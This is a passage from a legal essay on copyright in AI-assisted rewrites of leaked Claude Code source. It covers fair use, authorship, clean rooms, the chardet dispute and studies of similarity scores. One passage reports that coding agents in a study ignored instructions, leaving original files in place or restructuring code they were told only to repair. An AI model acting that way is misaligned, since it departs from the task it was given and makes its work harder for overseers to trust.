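Anthropic could still lose at the comparison stage. A court measures the importance of the copied material against the original program, and forty warnings are a tiny part of 512,000 lines. If the developer had translated only this module, the court might treat the copying as trivial. Similar copying across hundreds of modules would be harder to dismiss.

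The lists Jin mirrored in his early Python version are more like the nine groups than the forty warnings. Copyright does not protect individual names, so Anthropic would have to rely on how its engineers chose and arranged them as a whole. Codex could reproduce that arrangement without copying any working code.

### A filter for AI-written expression

The engineer typed nearly all of that module, but for the leaked code, a court would probably also need to filter out whatever Claude wrote without enough human direction. This step is untested, but *Altai*'s filtration already removes public domain material because the claimant has no copyright in it. The same reason applies to text that no human authored.

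If Claude wrote the whole module after the engineer typed one sentence, the court would exclude the groups and the warnings along with the other four elements, and would have nothing left to compare. The Python version could then keep all forty warnings word for word without infringing.

If the engineer wrote the warnings and Claude did the rest, Anthropic's copyright would cover only the warnings. A Python version could infringe by repeating them, but not by taking only the nine groups. If the engineer devised the groups and Claude wrote the warnings, Anthropic would have only a thin copyright in the grouping. A Python version that kept the groups but wrote the individual rules differently would probably not be close enough to infringe.

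The Python developer did the same thing in all of these examples. Whether it was lawful depends on how Anthropic made the original, which a developer could learn only from Anthropic's records. A careful developer would therefore have to assume that a person wrote every creative passage.

After filtering out Claude's text, the court would also need to ask whether a person had arranged the pieces in an original way.

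A claimant that refuses to separate the protected elements from the unprotected ones can lose the whole case. SAS Institute sued World Programming in Texas over a program that imitated its statistical software. World Programming produced evidence that many of the copied elements were unprotected, and SAS did not identify which ones were protected. In 2023, the Federal Circuit upheld the dismissal of SAS's copyright claim. If Jin could show that Claude wrote most of the code he had copied from, Anthropic could not safely answer that the program as a whole must contain something original.

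### Fair use of the copies Jin studied

Even if claw-code contains nothing protected, Jin copied the leaked code to make it. He had a copy on his computer, and Codex presumably sent parts of it to OpenAI's servers for processing. He would probably defend these copies as fair use. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the original's market.

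His best precedent is *Sega v. Accolade*. Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console, but Sega did not publish the technical details. Accolade bought Sega's cartridges, converted the machine code into readable form, worked out what the console required, and wrote its own games. The Ninth Circuit held that such copying is fair use when it is the only way to access a program's unprotected ideas and the copier has a legitimate reason for wanting them.

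The same court went a little further in *Sony v. Connectix* (2000). Connectix repeatedly copied the software built into Sony's PlayStation while developing a program that let people play PlayStation games on a computer. The finished program contained none of Sony's code. It competed directly with the console, but the court considered it a legitimate competitor and held that the copying was fair use.

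Accolade and Connectix copied because they needed to work out how to make a compatible product, but Jin could have built an agent without ever looking at Claude Code, as other companies had done. Accolade and Connectix had also bought the products they examined, whereas Anthropic never meant to release readable source code. The Federal Circuit said in *Atari v. Nintendo* that a person relying on fair use must have an authorized copy. But Atari had obtained its copy by deception, while anyone could download the leaked archive from Anthropic's own servers.

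In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court has since expressed doubt that a copier's bad faith matters to fair use at all. I think Jin would have a reasonable defence for the copies he studied if the finished program used only ideas from them. His defence would be much weaker for any copy of the archive that he published.

### Fair use of the finished program

If claw-code contains some of Anthropic's protected expression, *Google v. Oracle* is the obvious case for Jin to cite. Google copied about 11,500 lines of code from Java, a programming platform that Oracle owned, for its Android phones. The lines declared the names and organization of ready-made functions that programmers could call, and Google wrote its own code to carry the functions out. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that this was fair use, because programmers had already learned the names and Google had taken only what those programmers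 needed to use their skills on a new kind of device.

*When AI-Written Code Gets Rewritten by AI* cites the case for the opposite point, that such declarations remain protected in another programming language. But the Supreme Court only assumed for the sake of argument that the declarations were protected, and it decided the case on fair use.

Jin could use the decision to defend the commands that Claude Code's users type, because the users already know them. It helps him less with the names of internal subsystems. Few people outside Anthropic had seen those names in an organized form before the leak, so no community of programmers had learned to work with them.

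The Supreme Court took a stricter approach in *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023). Andy Warhol had based a portrait of Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine. Goldsmith also made money by licensing her photographs to magazines. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, a commercial use with the same purpose as the original, or a very similar one, will often fail the first factor unless the user has another strong justification for copying.

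Claw-code's purpose is very close to Claude Code's, and translating the code into another programming language does not change that. Jin could argue that he gives the program away, and Gitpedia's *Claw code* (2026) lists it under the open source MIT licence. But his README asked readers to sponsor the project, and a free substitute can damage a market as much as a paid one. The actual damage is hard to estimate because Anthropic makes money from access to its models, and some people who use a rival agent may still pay for Claude.

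Freire thinks nearly every factor favours Anthropic, partly because the copying covered essentially all of the code and a close rewrite spares competitors the cost of developing their own. This argument is persuasive for a complete translation, but it applies less well to the eight Python files of early April.

The most recent appeals decision on copying for a competing product is the Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026). Thomson Reuters runs Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each judgment. Ross, a start-up, wanted to train an AI search engine for judgments. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos with questions based on thousands of Westlaw's headnotes. The finished search engine showed users only passages from the judgments, which anyone may copy.

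On 29 September the Third Circuit held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair, because ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose to compete directly with Westlaw. The trial judge had reached the same result in 2025. According to Jenner & Block, he found that the purpose and market factors favoured Thomson Reuters and outweighed the other two, which favoured ROSS.

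ROSS lost even though its product displayed none of the copied text, so a programmer can't assume that copying code while developing a program is fair just because the final program contains none of it. ROSS had relied on *Sega* and *Connectix*. According to the legal news service MLex, Judge Bove pointed out at the hearing that those cases were about reverse engineering computer code, whereas ROSS already had the judgments and chose not to work from them. Jin could say that his case, unlike ROSS's, is about code, but Anthropic could answer that he too had an alternative.

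Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan 2026), written for a group that represents copyright owners, argues that the ruling weakens generative AI defendants' fair use defenses. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine. If so, courts that followed the ruling would filter out less of a program as unprotected, leaving more that a rewriter could infringe. The Third Circuit stressed that ROSS's system was not generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect parties to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. The decision does not bind California courts, which must still follow *Sega* and *Connectix*.

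Anthropic can object to Jin's AI rewrite of Claude Code without contradicting its own position on fair use, though that position could embarrass it. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge in California accepted its argument that training Claude on books was fair use. *When AI-Written Code Gets Rewritten by AI* describes a tension between that argument and any claim that Codex may not learn from Claude Code, but also gives the main difference. A model trained on millions of books does not replace any one of them, whereas Jin gave an AI one particular program and asked for another that does the same job.

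### What the Copilot ruling decided

In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), a California case the Ninth Circuit ruled on two weeks before the ROSS decision, programmers alleged that the AI coding tools Copilot and Codex sometimes reproduced their code almost verbatim but left out their names, copyright notices and licence terms. The ruling does not give people permission to rewrite programs with AI, though some may read it that way.

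Section 1202(b) of the Copyright Act prohibits people from removing or altering copyright management information, such as a copyright notice, without permission. On 16 September the court held that Copilot and Codex had not removed or altered any. It reasoned that, by the programmers' own account, the tools created new works that had never contained the information, and that leaving a notice out of a new work is different from removing it from an existing copy.

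The programmers had not claimed that the generated code infringed anybody's copyright, as EFF (2025) pointed out while the appeal was pending, so the court did not decide whether it did. The court also refused to consider their second theory, that the companies had removed notices when they prepared the training data, because the programmers had raised it too late. It did not decide whether the training was lawful, so CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) overstates the outcome in saying that the ruling "saves AI training". CCIA, a technology trade association that supported the companies in court, acknowledges that AI-generated code can infringe copyright, and that a close similarity can be evidence that somebody removed a notice.

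Suppose a leaked TypeScript file began with Anthropic's copyright notice. If Codex wrote a new Python file without the notice, its absence alone would not be enough for Anthropic to win under section 1202(b). If someone deleted the notice from the leaked file and reposted the rest, they would have removed it from an existing copy, but Anthropic would also have to prove what they knew and intended. Whether the Python file infringes Anthropic's copyright is a separate question.

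### Who owns the rewrite

Claw-code has the same authorship problem as Claude Code, and its makers have been even more open about it. Jin wrote that Codex agents did the whole port. The maintainers later said that an AI agent built the Rust version and that no human intervenes in the project. If the maintainers sued someone for copying claw-code, the defendant could quote these statements as readily as Jin could quote Cherny.

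Jin may own parts of the Python version. He could claim any passages of the README he wrote himself and any original structure he chose for the code. But he deliberately modelled that structure on Claude Code's, and he can't claim originality for what he copied. OpenAI's terms give him whatever rights OpenAI has in Codex's output, which may be none.

Freire says that the author of an unauthorized derivative work owns only their own contributions to it. But the author may not own even all of those, because section 103(a) of the Copyright Act denies protection to any part of a work in which the author has unlawfully used somebody else's copyrighted material. In *Anderson v. Stallone* (1989), a federal court in California held that a writer had no copyright in any of his unsolicited story for a fourth *Rocky* film, because the *Rocky* characters appeared throughout it. If Anthropic's protected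 expression appeared throughout claw-code in the same way, Jin could have no copyright even in the parts he created himself.

Claw-code may contain three kinds of material: a little that belongs to Jin or other contributors, a lot that belongs to nobody, and possibly some that belongs to Anthropic. The MIT licence can cover only the contributors' share.

The licence also does not protect users from copyright claims by Anthropic, because Jin cannot license what he does not own. Suppose a company builds claw-code into a product, and claw-code turns out to contain three pages of instructions that an Anthropic engineer wrote. The company has infringed Anthropic's copyright unless it has a defence such as fair use, even if it believed that the MIT licence covered everything.

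## Clean rooms and what similarity scores can show

A genuine clean room would give Jin a better defence than anything in his README. Copyright stops people from copying a work, but not from writing the same thing independently. In *Sheldon v. MGM* (1936), Judge Learned Hand wrote that someone who composed Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" without ever having known it would be its author. Similarly, a programmer who had never seen Claude Code could write an identical file, publish it and own a copyright in it.

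Independent creation is a complete defence to copyright infringement, however alike two programs are, because the claimant has to prove copying. Patent law is stricter, since someone who independently invents a patented method can still infringe the patent.

Claimants usually have to infer copying from access and similarity, so a clean room helps a defendant by showing that its programmers had no access to the original code. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation* (Willison, 2026) gives the best-known example. In 1982 Compaq wanted to clone the BIOS, the built-in software that starts an IBM personal computer. One team worked out what IBM's code did and wrote a specification, and another team wrote a new BIOS from it. Phoenix, which sold a rival BIOS clone, advertised that its programmer had never worked with Intel processors.

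### What NEC's clean room proved

*NEC v. Intel* (1989) was the first US trial in which a court accepted clean-room evidence, though NEC used it in an unusual way. Intel accused NEC of copying the microcode of Intel's 8086 and 8088 chips. Microcode is the set of built-in instructions a processor uses to carry out each command.

Intel pointed to several signs of copying: errors that appeared in both companies' microcode, how quickly NEC had finished, and how little documentation NEC had kept, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). NEC couldn't claim independent creation because its programmer had had access to Intel's code, so it argued that the hardware left few ways to write the microcode. After a first trial, the federal court in San Jose recorded in *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp* (1986) that both companies' chips ran the same instruction set and had some similar hardware, and that Intel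 did not claim that using the instruction set infringed its rights.

To support its argument, NEC hired an outside engineer, gave him the hardware but neither company's microcode, and asked him to write his own. Tech Monitor reported that NEC found the result very similar to Intel's, while Intel saw significant differences. Judge William Gray concluded that functional constraints explained the similarities in certain routines. He ruled that copyright protects microcode but that NEC had not infringed, a result Intel still called a victory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory*. Tech Monitor reported that he also ruled Intel had forfeited its copyrights by letting chips ship without a copyright notice, which the law required at the time.

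The outside engineer's code served as a control, showing how much resemblance the task itself would cause. It could not show that NEC's own programmer had worked independently. Jin could likewise hire a programmer who had never seen the leaked code to build a coding agent, and argue that anything the new agent shared with both Claude Code and claw-code came from the task. That argument would not explain any similarity between Claude Code and claw-code that the new agent lacked.

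### What the procedure requires

The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on the Use of Clean Rooms* (2025), guidance from an American legal institute that deals mainly with trade secrets, lists the usual components:

- developers who have no knowledge of the protected material;
- a separate team that writes the specification they work from;
- a monitor, or some other safeguard, that keeps the protected material away from the developers;
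- written instructions for running the process.

Companies often have a lawyer check the specification for copyrighted material before the developers see it. The specification should describe what the program does and leave out the original's names, comments and wording. The Sedona Conference also suggests recording who took part and having them sign a statement that they will follow the rules.

No law requires any of this, and the same guidance warns that a company can follow every recommendation and still end up with an ineffective clean room. Altai's rewrite succeeded in court with a simpler clean-room procedure. A developer who has already read the leaked files could at most help write the specification, and may also face a trade secret claim for reading them.

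### Three ways to use AI, and where each breaks the separation

An agent that reads the original code and rewrites it in the same session is not working in a clean room. Claw-code seems to have been written this way. Starting a new session does not help if the agent can still open the folder containing the original, and an instruction to ignore that folder is a weak barrier.

Two agents can do better if one reads the original and writes a specification, and the other writes the program from it. Both can run on the same model, since what a model reads in one session does not normally carry over to another unless a memory feature or a shared file passes it on. The greater risk is that the specification may pass on the original's wording. For the module that asks permission before risky commands, the specification could properly include a requirement to warn users before deleting anything. If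 it also quoted the engineer's forty warnings, the second agent could copy them without seeing the source code.

Tests can also bring elements of the original into the new program. Tests of behaviour push the new program towards the same function, which is lawful, but tests that compare file names and subsystems, as Jin's parity audit seems to have done, push it towards the same structure. If a developer who has read the original corrects the second agent's drafts, the separation depends on how much of the original that developer can disregard.

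The third possibility is harder to control, because a model may have been trained on the original. The Codex model Jin used probably was not trained on the readable files of version 2.1.88, since they had been public for only hours. Models trained later may have been, because there were many copies on GitHub. A developer who starts from an empty folder and asks one of those models for a coding agent could get passages of Claude Code without knowing it.

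People can infringe without remembering what they copied. In *Bright Tunes v. Harrisongs* (1976), a court held George Harrison liable for subconsciously copying an older song. Courts have not settled whether a model's training counts as access by the person who uses it, but a developer could hardly prove that the original was not in the model's training data.

Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, works out mathematically what a supplier would have to promise such a developer. Cohen imagines the same user doing the same things with a second version of the model, trained without one copyrighted work or anything derived from it. Since this version was not trained on the work, any copy it produces must come from the user or from chance.

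Cohen calls a training method (κ, β)-clean if it guarantees that any user whose chance of copying with the imagined model is at most β has a chance of at most κ with the real one. Suppose a supplier guaranteed a κ of one in a thousand for a β of one in a million. A developer who asked for "a permission check for risky commands" would almost never get Anthropic's forty warnings from a model that had not seen them, so the guarantee would cover that developer. Someone who pasted in the leaked file and asked for a copy would get one from either model, and could not blame the supplier.

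An earlier definition, near access-freeness, also compares the real model with one that never saw the work, but does so one prompt at a time. It caps the real model's chance of producing something substantially similar at 2<sup>k</sup> times the other model's chance, where k measures how far the two models may differ. Cohen proves that a model can meet this definition and still reproduce training data word for word, because a user can extract a little more with each prompt. This gap is serious for software because a coding agent calls its model many times in one session.

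Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single item in the training data can affect the model, does satisfy Cohen's definition. But the proof requires that no copyrighted work appear more than once in the data, counting everything derived from it. Popular code is about the worst case, because a supplier would have to find tens of thousands of copies of the leaked files and any rewrites derived from them. Cohen concedes that it is reasonable to doubt that suppliers can clean their data this thoroughly, and does not claim that the definition would protect anybody in court, where liability for infringement generally doesn't depend on fault.

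Telling a model not to copy does not reliably prevent copying. Colombo and colleagues had GPT-4 write more than 70,000 Java methods from the signatures and documentation of copyleft code. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that an explicit request to avoid copying had no reliable effect.

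### The chardet dispute

Four weeks before the leak, a dispute among open source developers raised most of these problems. Chardet is a widely used Python library that detects the character encoding of text. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a copyleft licence. Dan Blanchard, who had maintained it since 2012, wanted a more permissive licence, partly because the LGPL kept chardet out of Python's standard library. Corbet (2026) recalls in *The relicensing of chardet* that Blanchard said in 2021 there was no real way to change the licence.

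In early March 2026 Blanchard released version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence and called it a ground-up rewrite. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) reports that he made it with Claude Code in roughly five working days. Pilgrim argued that Blanchard had no right to change the licence, and that calling the release a complete rewrite was irrelevant because the maintainers had had "ample exposure" to the old code.

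Blanchard agreed that the people who wrote the new code had not been separated from people who knew the old code. But he called the clean-room method "a means to an end, not the end itself". The end was code that did not derive from the original, and he said he could show that by measurement. JPlag, a source-code plagiarism detector, had found a maximum similarity of 1.29 percent between version 7.0.0 and the release before it, compared with about 80 to 93 percent for other pairs of releases.

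Blanchard said he had written a design document, started in an empty repository without the old source, and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL code. He then reviewed and tested every piece. But Willison found in the published plans that Claude had consulted one old file, which lists character sets and their properties. Copyright protects little in a list of technical facts, so this casts more doubt on Blanchard's account of the process than on the finished code. Claude's training data also very probably included chardet.

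Both men claimed too much. Blanchard's exposure to the old code makes it hard for him to plead independent creation, but Pilgrim would still need to show that protected expression from that code survives in the new version. Richard Fontana, who helped write the LGPL's third version, commented that nobody had identified any such expression and that he saw no basis for requiring the new version to use the LGPL. That seems right on the public evidence. But Blanchard called the evidence for an independent work "clear", and a low similarity score cannot show that a work is independent. Corbet points out that a Lisp translation of chardet would also score very low, though most people would agree that it derived from the original.

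Pilgrim's position is a little awkward, because he made the first chardet by porting a Mozilla library from C to Python by hand. The disagreement had not reached a court when Hatta wrote in June.

### What JPlag measures

JPlag turns each program into a sequence of tokens, which are labels for kinds of code such as "assignment", "function call" or "start of loop". It then looks for runs of tokens that appear in both programs and reports how much of each program those runs cover. For Python, a run must normally contain at least 12 tokens to count.

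This method catches students who copy a classmate's homework and change the variable names, comments or layout, because those changes leave the tokens the same. But names, comments and the wording of messages are among the parts of a program that copyright protects most easily. A rewrite could repeat all forty of the engineer's warnings word for word and still score close to zero if the code around them had a different structure.

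A similarity score also depends on which program's length it is measured against. If an original has 1,000 tokens, a rewrite has 2,000, and 300 tokens match, the score is 30 percent measured against the original, 15 percent measured against the rewrite, and 22.5 percent if the two are averaged. A developer could report any of these figures, and there is no agreed threshold at which a score indicates copying.

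A high score is good evidence that somebody copied, but not that they infringed. Both programs may have taken the same passage from an open source library, or the matching code may be purely functional. If somebody reposted a file that Claude had written from a one-line request, the copy would score 100 percent, but reposting it probably would not be infringement under US law.

### An experiment with 69 rewrites

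Moumoula and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg tested what a low similarity score can show by giving coding agents full access to the original code. They chose six Python projects under copyleft licences and had AI models rewrite them through GitHub Copilot. The operator pasted in fixed prompts, typed "Continue" when an agent stopped, and never edited the code. The researchers then used a fixed set of five or six tests to compare each rewrite's output with the original's.

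In the first part, five models each rewrote the same face-swapping tool under three different prompts. All 15 rewrites passed the tests after the agents made repairs. The median similarity was 64 percent when the prompt asked the agent to keep the file layout, and 22 percent when it asked for a new architecture.

Three models produced the other 54 rewrites, each using the ground-up prompt three times on each of the six projects. The first session took a median of 30 minutes. Of these rewrites, 42 scored below the researchers' chosen threshold of 25 percent, and 34 of those also passed the tests.

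| Project | Lowest score (%) | Median (%) | Highest score (%) | Rewrites below 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-Live-Cam (face swapping) | 1.8 | 9.1 | 29.4 | 7 of 9 |
| Algo (private networks) | 2.2 | 6.8 | 48.2 | 7 of 9 |
| AgenticSeek (AI agent) | 5.7 | 14.0 | 28.3 | 8 of 9 |
| ChatTTS (speech) | 9.1 | 16.5 | 36.7 | 7 of 9 |
| PDFMathTranslate (translation) | 4.8 | 11.1 | 19.0 | 9 of 9 |
| Heretic (removing models' refusals) | 5.5 | 26.0 | 80.4 | 4 of 9 |

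Unrelated projects scored up to 10.5 percent against each other, and 22 of the 54 rewrites scored no higher than that against their originals. The agents had access to the original for every rewrite, so a low score does not show that a programmer worked without the original.

The scores also varied widely between runs with the same prompt, model and project. Claude's three attempts at Algo scored 48.2, 2.2 and 38.7 percent. Differences between such repeated runs accounted for 61 percent of the variance in scores, while the choice of model accounted for almost none. In 7 of the 18 combinations of model and project, the three runs fell on both sides of the 25 percent threshold.

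A developer can therefore run an agent several times and publish only the lowest score. In each of the 18 combinations, at least one of the three runs scored below 25 percent. Nothing suggests that Blanchard did this, but a reader who sees a single score can't rule it out. His 1.29 percent is in the range for unrelated code and slightly below the lowest of the 54 scores. The comparison with those scores is loose because most of the six projects rely heavily on other people's machine learning libraries, whereas chardet's value lies in its own algorithms.

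Some of the instability came from agents that didn't follow instructions and left original files in place or restructured the code when they were supposed to repair it. Leaving out Heretic, where old files had survived, reduced the share due to repetition to 52 percent. Scoring the rewrites before repair gave 54 percent. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not the strongest available in 2026, and a better agent might follow the prompts more consistently.

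### Looking for other traces of the original

Moumoula and colleagues also looked for other traces of the original in each rewrite. They measured what share of the original's imports (the outside libraries a program uses) appeared in the rewrite, and what share of a "fingerprint" made up of distinctive text, numbers, settings and function names. On average, rewrites kept 54 percent of the imports and 48 percent of the fingerprint, compared with about 10 and 13 percent for unrelated projects.

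That overlap is not strong evidence of origin, because other programs that do the same job show about as much of it. One of the researchers wrote a new version of each project from a specification, without copying the original. These versions also contained 54 percent of the original's imports on average, and about as much of its fingerprint as the rewrites did. Neither measure distinguished the two groups better than chance. Any face-swapping tool, for example, will probably import the same few image libraries, whoever writes it.

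The comparison has the same purpose as the work of NEC's outside engineer, but it is weaker. Each project had only one such program, and their author had read the originals, so none came from a clean room. The author also added code to them after seeing the first results, which changed the outcome for the face-swapping tool. The researchers conclude only that they found no difference, not that no trace could ever reveal a rewrite.

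### When the rewrite is in another language

These percentages don't apply to claw-code, because all 69 rewrites stayed in Python, while Jin's went from TypeScript to Python and then to Rust. JPlag's tokens are specific to each language, so it isn't designed to compare a TypeScript file with a Python one. Imports would be a poor guide too, because the two languages mostly use different libraries, and even a line-by-line translation would lose most of the original imports.

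The main lesson does carry over, and probably applies more strongly. If an agent can lower the score while staying in one language, a low score after a change of language is even weaker evidence that nothing was copied. A court would have to look at what survives translation, such as the wording of prompts and messages, the names of subsystems, and the way the program groups its rules. An expert could then check whether other coding agents, written by people who had never seen Claude Code, share those features. Any features those agents lacked would be better evidence of copying, though not necessarily of infringement.

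Jin wrote that he had studied the leaked code, which is better evidence of how claw-code came about than a similarity score could be. When a developer denies having seen an original, Moumoula and colleagues consider the record of the agent's session the best evidence: the prompts, the logs and the files in its workspace. A developer who wants to rely on a clean room should therefore keep those records from the start, give the coding agent only an approved specification, and block its internet access. These steps would not show what the model had learned in training.
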